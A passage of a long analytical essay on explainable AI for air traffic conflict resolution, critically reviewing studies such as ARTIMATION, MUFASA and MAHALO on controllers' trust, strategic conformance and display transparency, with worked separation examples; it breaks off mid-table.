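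The experts' averages support the 2024 paper. On the two statements together, the first nine experts gave the plain display 3.5 and the heat map 2.5. Even if the other two had given the heat map top marks and the plain display the lowest, the 11 experts' average would still have been slightly higher for the plain display. Cartocci and colleagues also tested whether experts and students responded differently to the two displays. They found so small a difference (p = 0.427) that if the experts favoured the plain display, the students must have too. The statistical test shows only that the ratings differed, not which display scored higher, so the paper, which the journal released as an unedited manuscript, may simply have reversed the direction. Each participant's ratings would show which display scored higher.

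The workload result avoids this contradiction, but it is less useful than it sounds because the index estimates how hard someone is working at a given moment, not their total effort. It divides the theta rhythm at the front of the brain, which strengthens with mental effort, by the alpha rhythm further back, which weakens with it. Participants said that the heat map took longer to analyse in complex conflicts. If they worked 10 per cent less hard but for 20 per cent longer, their total effort would rise by 8 per cent. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they report no measurements of either.

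### A second tool and the same preference

Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023) studied controllers' trust in a different kind of tool in *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*. The tool predicted which runway exit a landing aircraft would use and explained its predictions by showing the most important factors. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the presence of explanations affected brain activity and trust, but the study found no evidence that it affected how understandable the explanations were or whether they answered the controllers' questions. The controllers preferred no explanation.

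The agreement with ARTIMATION carries some weight because the tool, task and form of explanation were all different. It is limited evidence about conflict resolution, though, because a controller can soon check a predicted exit by watching the aircraft, but she has to act on a proposed turn before she can see whether it works. The effect on trust is also hard to count as evidence for or against giving reasons. If explanations change how much controllers trust a tool without helping them understand it, their trust may have little to do with how good the tool is.

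### What the preference is for

Cocchioni and colleagues drew design guidelines from ARTIMATION and a related project, MAHALO, and concluded: "As long as the system is effective, transparency is not necessarily required." ARTIMATION does not establish this, because the researchers did not compare a more effective system with a less effective one, or show some participants a track record and others none. The experts' preference was also conditional, since the 2022 paper reports that they just needed a solution, "assuming that the system can be trusted".

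The plain display showed the predicted CPA as well as the solution, which gave participants a check on the solution's outcome. The experts preferred this display to one with more information, but they did not compare it with a display that left out the CPA. They might have disliked losing the CPA as much as they disliked gaining the heat map.

The fuller displays would probably have had more support if the experts had been more used to them. According to the 2022 paper, the displays were dense, and people may need longer training to read them without strain. The experts had years of practice with simple displays and only a short introduction to the heat map and storyboard. With a few weeks' use, some might have learned to read a heat map at a glance. But a controller has to be able to read a display even on a bad day, and the experts may have been right to doubt that these designs would ever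 be quick enough.

The conflicts also came one at a time, in a simple simulation with nothing else to manage. Participants had up to a minute to study each display, which favoured explanation, but the experts still didn't want the extra information. The light workload put all three displays at a disadvantage, because participants expected AI help to be most useful when they were busy. Hurter and colleagues advise against giving explanations when a decision has to be quick, because explanations add to the controller's workload, but they base this advice on what participants expected to happen in a busy sector.

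These findings don't show which display is safest. Participants drew the solutions they wanted to give, so the researchers could have calculated how far apart the aircraft would have passed and compared the three displays, but the paper reports no such results. The researchers also didn't deliberately include bad advisories, and most participants thought the program's solutions were good, so an explanation meant mainly to expose bad advice had little chance to help. Some participants warned that once controllers trust a tool, they may carry out its suggestions without checking them, which is easy to do with a plain display that people can act on quickly.

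Some experts still wanted explanation, saying they would need more information and training on how the program worked before they could trust it. The experts' reactions also depended on whether the AI's solution matched their own, since a mismatch made them think twice whichever display they saw.

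## Does it matter more that the AI solves the problem as the user would?

A controller may care more about whether an AI solves the problem as she would than about its reasons or test results. Researchers call this match strategic conformance. Westin's doctoral thesis on air traffic control, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), distinguishes two kinds. Product conformance means the AI reaches the same solution as the controller, such as turning aircraft B left by 10 degrees. Process conformance means it reaches it in the same way, such as by weighing delay against distance.

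A match would appeal to a controller in a hurry because she can accept the left turn at once if she already had it in mind. Most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed didn't need an explanation when they agreed with the advisory. But a match doesn't show that the turn is safe unless the controller's own solution was right.

### Replays in disguise

Earlier attempts to build software that resolves conflicts like a controller could not guarantee that its solutions would match the controller's own. Researchers on a European project called MUFASA avoided this problem by recording controllers' solutions and playing them back as if they were a machine's advice.

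The sixteen controllers, from Shannon in Ireland, averaged two and a half years in the job and three were still trainees, though Westin calls them experienced. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Each conflict came up four times, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so that nobody would recognise it. In the fourth week, the controllers met the same conflicts again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half showed a colleague's different solution, which might turn the other aircraft or change its speed. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and gave them 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

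The controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues' (p = 0.005). They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as whether the advisory matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, they accepted some advisories because they checked less, which would be dangerous with a system that makes mistakes. Every advisory in this experiment worked, so checking less could do no harm, and the results show which solutions controllers liked but not whether conformance helps them tell good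 advice from bad.

The researchers were surprised that controllers rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256). TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 rejections.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The team looked for the cause in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) considered whether controllers are inconsistent over time, whether they are biased against machine advice, and whether the display had made the advice hard to understand.

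Inconsistency could account for all of the rejections. Let c be the probability that a controller would choose her earlier solution again. Suppose she always accepts an advisory that matches her present choice, and accepts any other workable advisory 56.6 per cent of the time, as the Irish controllers did with their colleagues' solutions. She will then accept a replay with probability

c + (1 − c) × 0.566

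This comes to 75 per cent when c is 0.42. Controllers would have to change their minds about more than half of the conflicts.

Whether they are that changeable depends on what counts as the same solution. The Swedish controllers resolved one conflict, between two aircraft crossing at a right angle, four times. Only three of the 14 consistently chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right. On the broader choice of sending the aircraft behind the other one or in front of it, seven consistently chose behind, four consistently chose in front, and three did each twice. The 11 consistent controllers are weaker evidence of a stable strategy than they seem, because about nine of the 14 would have looked consistent by chance. Someone who tossed a coin each time would make the same choice at least three times out of four in 62.5 per cent of cases.

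In the thesis, Westin analysed the solutions from all three of his experiments and reached a similar conclusion. Controllers were fairly consistent about broad strategy, such as whether to pass in front or behind and whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent about whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. An exact replay reproduces those details, so a controller might reject it while still following the same general strategy.

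Asking controllers what they prefer may not help. Seven of the Swedish controllers consistently sent the same aircraft behind the other. When researchers later asked how they would like to resolve that conflict, none chose this solution and four chose the reverse.

The test for bias against machines was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers received advisories that supposedly came from another controller in one session and from automation in the other. They accepted 19 of the 20, which left no room for a difference. Two admitted accepting advisories they disagreed with, and one controller wrote that there had been "no reason to distrust them". In the questionnaires, the controllers on average rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the two sources did not really differ. How well an advisory seems to match a user's own solution may therefore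 depend partly on where the user thinks it came from.

The third factor was the display, and the nine trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram. One version showed the danger zones only at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed them at every speed it could fly, which made it easier to see which aircraft caused each zone. The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but thought it explained the advisories much better. They accepted advisories equally often with both versions.

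Westin and colleagues concluded that inconsistency could have caused the rejections in Ireland and that they had too little evidence to blame the source or the display. They also said they had replicated the benefit of conformance, which overstates their result. The trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of conformal advisories (14 out of 18) and 66.7 per cent of the others (12 out of 18). *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, another account of the trainee experiment, reports that the effect was not significant.

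The fuller display also seemed to change how some trainees resolved conflicts, with more use of speed. The researchers had based the "conformal" advisories on solutions from the simpler display, so some may no longer have matched what the trainees would have done. Any designer who wants to both personalise and explain advice faces this difficulty, because a good explanation can change what the user would have chosen.

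### Personal, group and optimised advisories

MUFASA varied how closely the advisory matched the controller's own solution but provided little evidence about explanation. Its successor, MAHALO, varied both the match and the explanation in the same experiment. Westin and colleagues discarded the data of two of their 34 controllers because of errors. This left 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 16.

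Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand: six scenarios, six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advisory.

The personal advisory was meant to match what that controller would do. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's 36 solutions, but these were too few for it to learn reliably. They instead built each personal model from patterns in the six solutions the controller had given to the same conflict. The group advisory came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, with 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden. The optimised advisory came from a program that had learned by trial and error, without using the controllers' solutions, to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

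There were also three levels of transparency: the heading alone, the heading with the solution space diagram, and both with a written explanation that gave the target CPA. Four to six weeks after the first session, every controller saw all nine combinations of the three kinds of advisory and three displays in each of two scenarios, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. An automated agent handled the routine work, and the simulation paused after each response so controllers could rate the advisory.

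Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Controllers tended to respond less favourably when displays were more transparent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The type of advisory had clearer effects, though no type was best on every measure.

| | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target CPA of the optimised advisory | 6.6 miles | 7.7 miles | 10.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
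| Effect of advisory type on agreement | p = 0.003 | No main effect | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Advisories with the highest agreement | Optimised | Depended on the display | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Difference in acceptance among the nine combinations | p = 0.001 | Not significant | p < 0.001 | p = 0.006 |

The results for acceptance are harder to interpret than those for agreement. The statistical test compared all nine combinations at once, so a significant result shows that some differed but not whether the advisory or the display was responsible. Only two of the researchers' pairwise comparisons passed their corrected threshold. Both were in Sweden, and each compared two advisories on the same display. In one, the controllers favoured the optimised advisory over the group advisory, and in the other they favoured the group advisory.

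The optimisation program had different options in the two countries and produced very different advice, so the results don't show that Italians like optimised solutions and Swedes prefer their own. In Italy it proposed a small turn about 20 seconds into the scenario, with a fairly tight separation. In Sweden it waited more than a minute and a half and aimed for a separation of over 10 miles. The controllers may simply have been reacting to these differences in the advice.

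In Italy's 68-degree scenario, controllers rated the personal advisories, which were built from their own solutions, as less similar to those solutions than the optimised advisories. They also changed the optimised advisories less, altering the separation by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal ones. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn and the separation across their six attempts, which gave the researchers little basis for a personal advisory.

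This failure does not refute the idea that controllers favour advisories like their own solutions. Across the simulations, controllers tended to agree more with advisories they rated as more similar to their own solutions. But the same person gave both ratings in the same pause, and someone who likes an advisory may well decide that she would have done the same.

### Preferred separation

The type of advisory and the display interacted significantly only in Italy's 134-degree scenario (p = 0.011). There, as the display became more transparent, controllers agreed more with the group advisories and less with the personal and optimised ones. Westin and colleagues attribute the effect of transparency to the CPA, because a controller who sees only a heading has to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass, while one who sees the target CPA can compare it directly with the separation she likes.

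One controller might prefer to keep the crossing aircraft A and B 6 miles apart, and another 10. If the screen shows "Turn B left 10 degrees", both may accept it as about right. If it adds "CPA 8.0 miles", the first controller can see that she would rather turn B by 6 degrees, and the second by 14. The extra information makes both less likely to accept the advisory unchanged, although the turn is as safe as before.

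The interaction alone is weak evidence for this account. The researchers had four measures that suited this kind of test, in two scenarios at two sites. If all 16 tests were independent and there were no real interactions, the chance of finding a p-value as low as 0.011 would still be about one in six. The direction of the effect also partly contradicts the account. If controllers were comparing the CPA with their own preference, greater transparency should have increased their agreement with the personal advisories, but agreement fell. Perhaps the personal models had got the controllers' preferences wrong, and a clearer display exposed the mistake.

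Better evidence comes from comparing controllers with different preferences. Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation in the first session was to the optimised advisory's target. In Italy's 134-degree scenario, with the written explanation on the screen, the half with closer preferences was more likely to accept the optimised advisory (p = 0.014). Their median change to the separation was zero, while the other half's was 2.57 miles. In Sweden's 134-degree scenario, both halves reduced the separation, the closer half by a median of 1.05 miles and the other half by 3.24 miles.

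The 68-degree scenario in Italy suggests that showing the CPA can reverse an opinion. On the plainest display, controllers whose preferences were further from the optimised advisory agreed with it more (p = 0.031). With the written explanation, those with closer preferences agreed more, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.094).

Westin and colleagues could make 84 such comparisons (seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two sites), of which about four would be significant by chance. They found 11 significant differences, and ten favoured the controllers with closer preferences. The comparisons overlap too much to calculate exactly how likely this result is by chance, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

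Two of the 11 concerned understanding. Controllers whose preferences were closer to the advisory were more likely to say they understood why the system had suggested it, even though both halves saw the same information. That casts some doubt on the ratings of understanding in other experiments, including ARTIMATION, because people may say they understand a suggestion when they mean they would have done the same.

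### Should transparency increase acceptance?

Westin and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to expect transparency to make controllers more favourable. They argue that transparency should help controllers make an informed decision about whether a solution suits the situation, and that understanding a solution better need not make them more likely to accept it. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, adds that if an algorithm is working badly, making it transparent should lower acceptance.

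This is the right standard, but MAHALO does not show that transparency meets it. Westin and colleagues describe no condition with deliberately faulty advice, so we don't know whether the written explanation would have helped controllers catch a bad advisory. The optimised advisories all aimed for at least 6.6 miles of separation, above the 5-mile minimum, so controllers who used the CPA to adjust them were bringing a safe solution closer to what they preferred.

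The controllers' preferences may still have been sensible. A controller who wants more than 6.6 miles may be allowing for wind or for a pilot who is slow to turn. One who reduces 10.5 miles to 8 may be saving an airline some fuel. The experiment cannot distinguish these reasons from habit because it measured the size of the changes, not whether they improved the outcome.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the project, is less careful. It sorts systems into four types by whether they are conformal and whether they are transparent. It calls a system that is conformal but not transparent "confusing", because the user would react, "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why". It then claims that MAHALO found the greatest benefits with this type, and that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system does the right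 thing.

MAHALO's results support the conclusion that the type of advisory affected controllers' opinions more than the transparency of the display did. They don't show that proven performance matters more than explanation, because MAHALO, like ARTIMATION, did not vary the system's accuracy. The paper's conclusion can be read that way because it seems to use "the right thing" to mean the correct solution, whereas in the classification it means what the controller would have done. Controllers also didn't consistently prefer personal advisories on a plain display. In the 2022 results, Italian controllers in the 68-degree scenario preferred the optimised advisories.

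### What conformance might cost

Conformance seems to increase acceptance in other fields as well as aviation. *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* describes a field experiment in which people accepted more advice from a decision-support system that behaved like them. But acceptance is a poor reason to use a system that adds nothing to what its users would have done anyway.

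Suppose an AI can find a turn that saves 2 miles of flying compared with the controller's own. At the acceptance rates in MUFASA, she would accept such advisories 57 per cent of the time and otherwise use her own solution, so the AI would save an average of 1.1 miles per conflict. If the AI copied her solution instead, acceptance would rise to 75 per cent, but no distance would be saved. She would still save some time and effort, which may be worth having in a busy sector. Westin accepts that a conformal system's solutions will not necessarily be better than the user's. He expects product conformance to be most useful where there is no objective standard for the best solution. Where there is one, he favours process conformance, because a computer can apply the controller's own criteria more accurately and consistently than she can.

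Training an AI to imitate the user also removes a check on her mistakes. If a controller overlooks a third aircraft, the AI may overlook it too, and she will be pleased that it agrees with her. Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that conformance "will sometimes just reproduce human errors". A system that works independently would be more likely to propose a different solution, and the experts in ARTIMATION said that a mismatch made them think twice. Disagreement may therefore make an advisory more useful, even though it makes users less likely to accept it.

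For this reason, one of the team's suggestions is troubling. They propose that a new system should begin by closely matching each controller, then gradually introduce better solutions of its own as trust grows. This might well overcome users' initial resistance to a good system. But they would trust it because it had agreed with them, which is no evidence about the quality of its later solutions. Westin himself warns in the thesis that personalised systems can influence trust independently of how well they perform.

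Personalisation also has practical drawbacks. Controllers work in pairs and hand over traffic, so they need to understand what a colleague has done and why. Training is meant to make their working styles more alike, and a system that adapts to each person could make them less so. Personalised advice can also constrain controllers. MAHALO's advisories always turned a single aircraft, but some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly, and CORDIS notes that advice can steer people towards a particular kind of solution.

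A compromise is to let the controller set the separation and the AI look for the best solution that achieves it. Westin and colleagues suggest this as a subject for research, and respecting the controller's preference would often lengthen the flight only slightly. Suppose that B flies its new heading until it has covered 44 miles of its route, then returns to the route at the same angle. Turning by 6 degrees for a CPA of 6 miles adds about half a mile to the flight, and turning by 14 degrees for 10 miles adds 2.7. The more cautious controller would delay the flight by only about 17 seconds more than the less cautious one. In a conflict among five aircraft, a wide margin could rule out some solutions, but MUFASA and MAHALO tested only conflicts between two.

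Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend that the AI look for the best solution rather than make imitation its main goal. It should adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where feasible and explain itself when it goes against them. This would reserve explanations for the cases when the controller is most likely to want one. But to identify those cases, the system would have to predict what she would do, and MAHALO's personal models could not do that reliably even for a conflict she had already resolved six times.

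## Which conflicts and priorities call for an explanation?

If a system cannot predict what a controller would do, it cannot limit its explanations to the advisories that will surprise her. It can still calculate many features of the conflict, such as how many aircraft are involved, how fast they are closing and which of them an advisory would move. Some of these features might indicate in advance when she will want an explanation.

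### How conflicts differ

Geometry and closing speed determine how quickly a conflict develops. Two aircraft flying at 480 knots approach each other at 16 miles a minute head-on and at about 11 when crossing at a right angle. If one follows the other and is only 12 knots faster, it gains a mile every five minutes. In a slow catch-up, the controller has plenty of time to read an explanation, and she may wonder why the AI proposed anything at all. In a head-on conflict she has little time to read one, but she is also unlikely to doubt that at least one aircraft has to move.

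Mallard, the research system in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, sorts conflicts into 36 classes, based on four combinations of climbing, descending and level flight, three types of heading (head-on, crossing or parallel) and three categories of relative speed. For each class it tries solutions in a set order. When one aircraft is overtaking another, for example, it starts with a change of speed or a temporary move to a parallel lane. This makes it easy to explain, in one line on a screen, why two conflicts that look alike received different advice. Either they belong to different classes, perhaps because one aircraft is faster than it seems, or the usual solution would have caused a new conflict with a third aircraft.

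Controllers who know where a tool is weak can interpret its output without an explanation, though some learned about those weaknesses by being caught out. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, report discussions with 12 UK controllers about the software they already use. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed around a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another thought 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on" but had been caught out by the rest.

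A new AI system has no such history with its users, so explanations might be most useful at the start. Controllers treat each other in much the same way. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) found that controllers make their intentions more explicit with someone they don't know well, and rely more on shortcuts and unspoken agreements with a familiar colleague.

Knock-on effects are harder for a controller to judge than the immediate conflict, especially if they occur in another sector. An advisory that takes account of traffic there may use information she doesn't have, and Guo and colleagues would expect an explanation to be useful in that case. The order in which a program resolves conflicts can matter too. The algorithm in *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) looks for the least intrusive change that resolves each conflict, and each change affects the conflicts it resolves afterwards. An aircraft might therefore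 have to turn only because the program dealt with another one first. Explaining the turn as the least intrusive change would be accurate, but it would leave out the order, which a controller might dispute.

### What eight controllers wanted explained

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about what they wanted explained. The controllers had an average of 7.8 years' experience, and the video sessions lasted between two and three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector at peak time, in which an AI detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of eleven goals, such as making sure the advisory is safe or writing a report, the researchers asked whether the controllers would accept the advisory, whether they would need an explanation and what it should contain. The controllers then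 sorted the goals by importance.

Reports were not the only purpose for which the controllers wanted explanations. Six wanted to know why the AI gave different advice for two conflicts that looked similar, partly to find out whether they had missed something themselves. Six also wanted explanations when they were trying to learn from the AI. One gave the example of an aircraft that has to climb through three others approaching from different directions, and wanted to understand how the AI would choose the headings. (The experts in ARTIMATION expected explanations to be less useful in complex conflicts, but they were thinking of live traffic rather than learning.)

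Seven of the eight controllers needed no explanation when they agreed with the AI, but only half wanted one when they disagreed. One said that explanations were usually unnecessary after rejecting an advisory, while another thought an explanation could completely change the decision. This is a problem for Cocchioni and colleagues' proposal that a system should explain itself when it goes against the controller's preferences, since half of these controllers might not want to read the explanation.

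The table shows the three goals that the controllers ranked highest and the two they ranked lowest.

| Goal | Demand for an explanation | Median rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the advisory is safe | Strong | 1.5 |
| Decide whether to trust a new system | One wanted it, two wanted it on demand, five did not need it | 3.25 |
| Avoid disrupting traffic in another sector | Half wanted it | 3.5 |
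| Write a report | All eight wanted it | 9.25 |
| Explain the decision to a supervisor | Seven wanted it | 9.5 |

Controllers wanted explanations most often for the goals that mattered least to them. They ranked reports and communication low because they saw these as work for managers, with little direct effect on live traffic. Their wish for explanations here is understandable because a report on a decision has to give reasons, whereas a controller can often keep two aircraft apart without knowing why a program chose a particular turn.

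The answers about trust give weaker support for explanation. Deciding whether to trust a new system was the second most important goal, but five of the eight controllers did not need an explanation when they were in doubt. One said that people who distrust an AI will be sceptical of its explanations too. The interviews fit better with Fennedy and colleagues' point that people come to trust a system through evidence of reliable performance than with their description of explanations as "trust builders".

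The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and the controllers agreed very little about the order. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures such agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). It follows from the published test statistic, χ² = 16.05, with n = 8 controllers and k = 11 goals:

W = χ² / [n(k − 1)] = 16.05 / 80 = 0.20

A and B's conflict is based on area control, but only three of the eight controllers were qualified for that work. The other five handled traffic nearer airports. Every controller also imagined the same conflict each time. The interviews therefore provide some evidence about which purposes call for an explanation, but much less about which kinds of conflict do.

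### Why should the higher aircraft go first?

One of the eleven goals concerned priority. The controllers imagined noticing that when problems were equally urgent, the AI resolved those of higher aircraft first. Several demanded a reason, and three said there had to be a good one. One of the three insisted that "any conflicting aircraft should be treated equally". Another wondered whether the higher aircraft was faster. A fourth controller suggested breaking ties by an objective criterion such as time, even if the difference was only a second. One also wanted to know whether the preference was useful or just a result of the system's design.

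A track record of safe solutions would not satisfy these controllers, because both orders might be equally safe. Existing rules do not settle the order either when two aircraft have equally urgent conflicts and no special status. The FAA tells US controllers to serve aircraft "first come, first served" as circumstances permit, with a list of exceptions. The UK aviation regulator, the CAA, has a similar rule for handling requests in its *CAP 797 Supplementary Instruction*, which puts emergencies and ambulance flights with lives at stake first, followed by other humanitarian flights and police flights.

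In practice, controllers have many other reasons for changing the order. A controller writing in AVweb's *Who's on First?* explains that the flow of traffic sometimes requires it, and Flying's *First Come, First Served* adds aircraft type, speed, route and weather. Because so many reasons are acceptable, a controller cannot tell from the AI's order alone which of them applied, or whether any did. The AI might favour the higher aircraft because it is faster, or only because the program goes through its list from the top down.

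Explaining each decision might not reveal a bias, though, because a program could give a plausible reason every time and still favour higher aircraft far more often than it should. A record of past decisions would be a better way to find out. If the program broke ties fairly, the higher aircraft would go first in 17 or more of 20 independent ties only about once in 800 sets of 20. The record can show a pattern, and someone then has to explain whether there is a good reason for it. If there is, controllers could learn the rule in training and would need a reason on the screen only when the program departed from it.

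An explanation can also identify the aircraft that matter without explaining their order. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model on four months of traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea to predict aircraft movements. The model produces attention scores, which the researchers interpret as showing how much each aircraft influences another. In one example, aircraft AC3 was due to land before AC8 until a controller gave AC8 a more direct route. AC8 then moved ahead, and AC3's attention score for AC8 rose. The score correctly identified AC8 but did not show why it should land first. The researchers supplied the reason themselves, which was that AC8 would have had a much longer flight without the direct route. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet established how the model's attention relates to a controller's.

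### Is a safety margin an explanation?

Both sides can cite the controllers' wish to see the closest point of approach (CPA) and the safety margin as support. One way to tell which side it supports is to ask whether the same figures from a separate tool would satisfy the controller. If an independent check showing that B will pass A at 8 miles answers all her questions, she wanted evidence of performance, but if she still wants to know why B should turn and not A, she wants an explanation.

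By this test, the controllers often wanted evidence. One asked for "tolerance thresholds and safety levels", and another for an easy way to see the outcome of accepting an advisory. But some of their safety concerns called for more than evidence. One controller wanted to know whether a questionable advisory was a calculated risk or simply unsafe, and another wanted to make sure that an unsafe advisory would not happen again. Controllers cannot resolve either concern from the CPA, because both depend on how the program makes its decisions.

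A single CPA is incomplete even as evidence of performance. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, on exercises for trainee controllers at NATS, a UK air traffic control provider. Falcon always kept aircraft at least the minimum distance apart, but the assessor found several situations in which it had not *ensured* safety. To ensure separation, a controller gives instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the weather changes or a pilot responds late, and she tries to choose instructions that will remain safe even if she gives no more.

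Suppose that aircraft B is climbing from below aircraft A to a level above it. A program predicts that B will be 2,000 feet higher than A when their paths cross. If B climbs more slowly than expected, the two could be at the same level when they cross. A careful controller might first clear B to a level 1,000 feet below A, and let it climb further once the two have passed. A screen that showed only the program's prediction would make the uninterrupted climb look fine. The screen could also show how close the aircraft would come if B climbed slowly. That would still be evidence of performance, but much closer to what a controller means by safe.

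### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching the same two agents run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules that researchers built from expert interviews and training materials, and does not plan beyond its next instruction. Falcon uses an optimisation program to plan routes and levels for all the aircraft together. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display marked as "relevant" any others that limited what that aircraft could safely do. With Falcon, the display also showed the planned paths.

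In one case, the display revealed poor judgement by Hawk, which had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At that rate, an aircraft 10 miles behind would take 25 minutes to close to the 5-mile minimum. At 480 knots, it would fly 200 miles in that time and might well have left the sector.

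A check of the CPA would probably have missed this mistake. An overly cautious agent keeps the aircraft far apart, so every figure looks safe, but the controller and pilots may have to deal with unnecessary instructions. This is a point in favour of explanation, although the controllers only watched the agents and did not have to accept or reject advice. Procter and colleagues also had no group that watched without the display, and they do not say how many controllers took part, so we don't know how many would have noticed the problem anyway.

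The display was less helpful when the agent made a mistake other than misjudging which aircraft were relevant. It did not show the controllers why Hawk was needlessly keeping aircraft AKK8 on assigned headings. A better explanation would have shown what Hawk was waiting for, if anything. Mallard's plans contain this information because each instruction has a condition, such as resuming the route once the aircraft are more than 5 miles apart.

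Falcon's display explained more, but one controller found it "a lot to interpret". Falcon finds the aircraft relevant to a new arrival, then the aircraft relevant to those, and so on, before planning for the whole group. In heavy traffic, a full explanation of one turn could therefore include most of the aircraft in the sector.

The controllers found it helpful to see the agents' reasoning, but their trust depended on how well the agents controlled the traffic. Each time an agent failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, they became more negative about it. They may well have been right. When Carvell and colleagues tested the agents in January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety. (Procter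 and colleagues may have used different versions.)

Carvell and colleagues also asked at least seven instructors to score the same recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Kendall's coefficient of agreement was 0.64, compared with 0.20 for the importance of the goals in the interviews. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but controllers seem to agree more about what good control looks like than about what they need an AI for. In Procter's study, the 12-knot case and AKK8 both prompted questions because the agent did something a competent controller would not. Better control might therefore remove some of the need for explanation.

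### A conflict between three aircraft

Even good control can raise questions when the controller has several aircraft to choose from. Suppose a third aircraft, C, is flying parallel to B, 9 miles to its left, at the same speed and level. Other traffic occupies the levels above and below. Without C, the controller would turn B left by 10 degrees so that it passed behind A. The table compares this turn with some alternatives, assuming no wind. Each aircraft turns back towards its route as soon as it can without reducing its smallest distance from the aircraft it is avoiding.

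| Advisory | Smallest distance between A and B | Smallest distance between B and C | Extra flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 miles | 9.0 miles | None |
| Turn B left 5 degrees | 5.4 miles | 5.5 miles | 0.3 miles |
| Turn B left 10 degrees | 8.0 miles | 2.2 miles | 1.2 miles |
| Turn B right 20 degrees | 7.5 miles | 9.0 miles | 6.5 miles |
| Turn B and C left 10 degrees | 8.0 miles | 9.0 miles | 1.2 miles each |
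| Turn A left 10 degrees | 8.0 miles | 9.0 miles | 1.4 miles |

A and C stay more than 9 miles apart in every case. If the AI aims for at least 7 miles between each pair, only the last three advisories qualify. It chooses to turn A, which adds the least flying and moves only one aircraft.

The controller may well question turning A, because A will reach the crossing point first and she would expect it to keep its route while B gives way. A and B would be 8.0 miles apart whether A turns, B turns or both B and C turn, so the distance between them does not explain the choice. A useful explanation would start with what is wrong with the solution she probably expected: "Turning B left would take it within 2.2 miles of C. Turning A adds 1.4 miles; turning B right adds 6.5." She can check on her radar that C is in the way, but a message that A had the highest priority score would give her nothing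 to check.

This reason also shows her where she might disagree. Turning B left by 5 degrees would keep all three aircraft legally separated and add only 0.3 miles. She may prefer that turn if she is comfortable with margins of about half a mile above the minimum. The reason on her screen should therefore mention the 7-mile target, or she may think the AI overlooked the smaller turn.

It should also mention any effect on the next sector. If the sector boundary is 60 miles ahead of A, A will still be nearly 6 miles off its route when it crosses. The controller on the other side would have to agree to this, and might have traffic in the way.

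The choice of A would be harder to defend if A were an ambulance flight carrying a patient whose life was at risk. The AI may not know about the patient, and the controller could notice this if the reason it gives mentions only distances. She could then let A continue and turn B and C instead, which would add 2.4 miles in total.

If C were 20 miles to the left of B instead of 9, B could turn left and pass behind A, as the controller would expect. The screen would then need to show only the turn and the 8.0 miles.

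## Do planners need more explanation than people in real-time control?

The controller with A and B on her screen has about a minute, while someone planning the next day's traffic has hours and could read a page or more about each proposal. Explanations take time to read, so they should suit planning, training and review better than live control. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure, and think a controller in a hurry needs to be told only the separation the advisory aims for. But they drew mainly on two experiments in which everyone was resolving conflicts, so their advice about planning rests largely on what controllers imagine planners need.

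### From the day before to the day after

The table compares the stages at which someone might want a reason for the AI's advice.

| Stage | Time to decide | Chance to undo a mistake | People to persuade | Form an explanation can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
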